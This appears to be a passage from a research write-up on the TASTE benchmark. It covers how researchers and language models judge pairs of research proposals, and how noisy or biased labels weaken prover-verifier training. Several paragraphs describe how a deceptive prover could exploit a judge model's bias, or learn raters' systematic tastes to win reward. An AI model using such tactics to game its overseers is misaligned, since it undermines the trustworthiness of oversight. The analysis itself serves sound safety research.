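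Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It helped only when a researcher felt sure afterwards, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgements and kept only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of these pairs. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers who had rated it and compared the two scores. The estimate is therefore not quite the agreement between two people who have read the same two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

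More time might help a little. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each set of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader who commented on the announcement by Baig and colleagues doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

But haste explains only part of the disagreement. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 6% because both found the text confusing. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about earlier work. A further 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Careful reading won't settle those last two kinds, and there may be no fact that could settle the last one.

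Models did much worse than the researchers. Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about 40% of the time. Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some real ability here. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it rose by the same amount when it scored each proposal separately.

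Fable 5 did worse on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models focused on this anyway, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. A deceptive prover could exploit a bias like this simply by pointing out how well the worse proposal answers the question.

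Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. By the rule that Elasky and colleagues suggest, a model arguing about these proposals would do little to help another model judge them, because neither can tell which proposal the researchers would prefer.

Models look much better when they are judged by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a research problem and has it design experiments one at a time, which a separate coding agent runs. The score depends on the model's progress and the computing power its experiments use. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a different skill, since the model can learn from each result before it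 plans the next experiment. Still, it suggests that a poor score on TASTE may reflect what the labels measure as well as what the models can do.

### Paying provers by a noisy label

To see what labels like these would do to the comparison game, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher picks it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

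$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 77% corresponds to $a \approx 87\%$, and agreement of 53% corresponds to $a \approx 62\%$. Under these assumptions, about 13% of TASTE's labels are for the wrong proposal.

When a pair is labelled wrongly, the helpful prover has to argue for the worse candidate and is rewarded more the more persuasive it is, while the deceptive prover argues for the better one. If the deceptive prover gives a sound argument and the verifier accepts it, training treats the verifier's correct judgment as an error.

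The equilibrium theorem no longer applies either, because it assumes a verifier that always agrees with the labels. Even a verifier that always identified the better candidate couldn't predict which labels were wrong. It would minimize its average loss by giving the better candidate a probability of 87%, which would result in a loss of 0.39 (using natural logarithms). A verifier that gave each candidate a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

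If the errors in the labels are random, this is mostly a matter of cost. The better candidate still wins more often than it loses, so the verifier can learn the right lesson from enough examples. The average signal shrinks by a factor of $2a-1$, and the number of examples needed for the same precision grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

Labels from researchers who agree 77% of the time require about twice as many examples as perfect labels would, and 53% agreement requires about 17 times as many. The filtering in TASTE is well worth doing on this measure, although it discards most of the judgements.

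Systematic errors in the labels are more dangerous than random ones, and more data doesn't remove them. Suppose the researchers overrate proposals that use a fashionable technique. A prover that picks its own side and always picks the better proposal matches 87% of the labels, but one that has learned the researchers' tastes can match more and get a higher reward. Baig and colleagues saw a hint of this when they gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, and the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Shared tastes also raise agreement, so the labels could be less than 87% accurate even though the researchers agree 77% of the time. Peer prediction, which Qiu and colleagues use to train models without labels, is also vulnerable to mistakes that many people share.

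Noisy labels also make it hard to test whether a verifier is sound. A perfect verifier would appear to be wrong on 13% of comparisons, so a flaw that let a prover win 1% of comparisons it should lose would be hard to detect. An attacker's score would be unreliable too, because some of its apparent successes would be good arguments for the better candidate. On grade-school maths, researchers can count an attack as successful when the verifier accepts a wrong number, but on research proposals they would first have to find out whether the verifier or the label was wrong.
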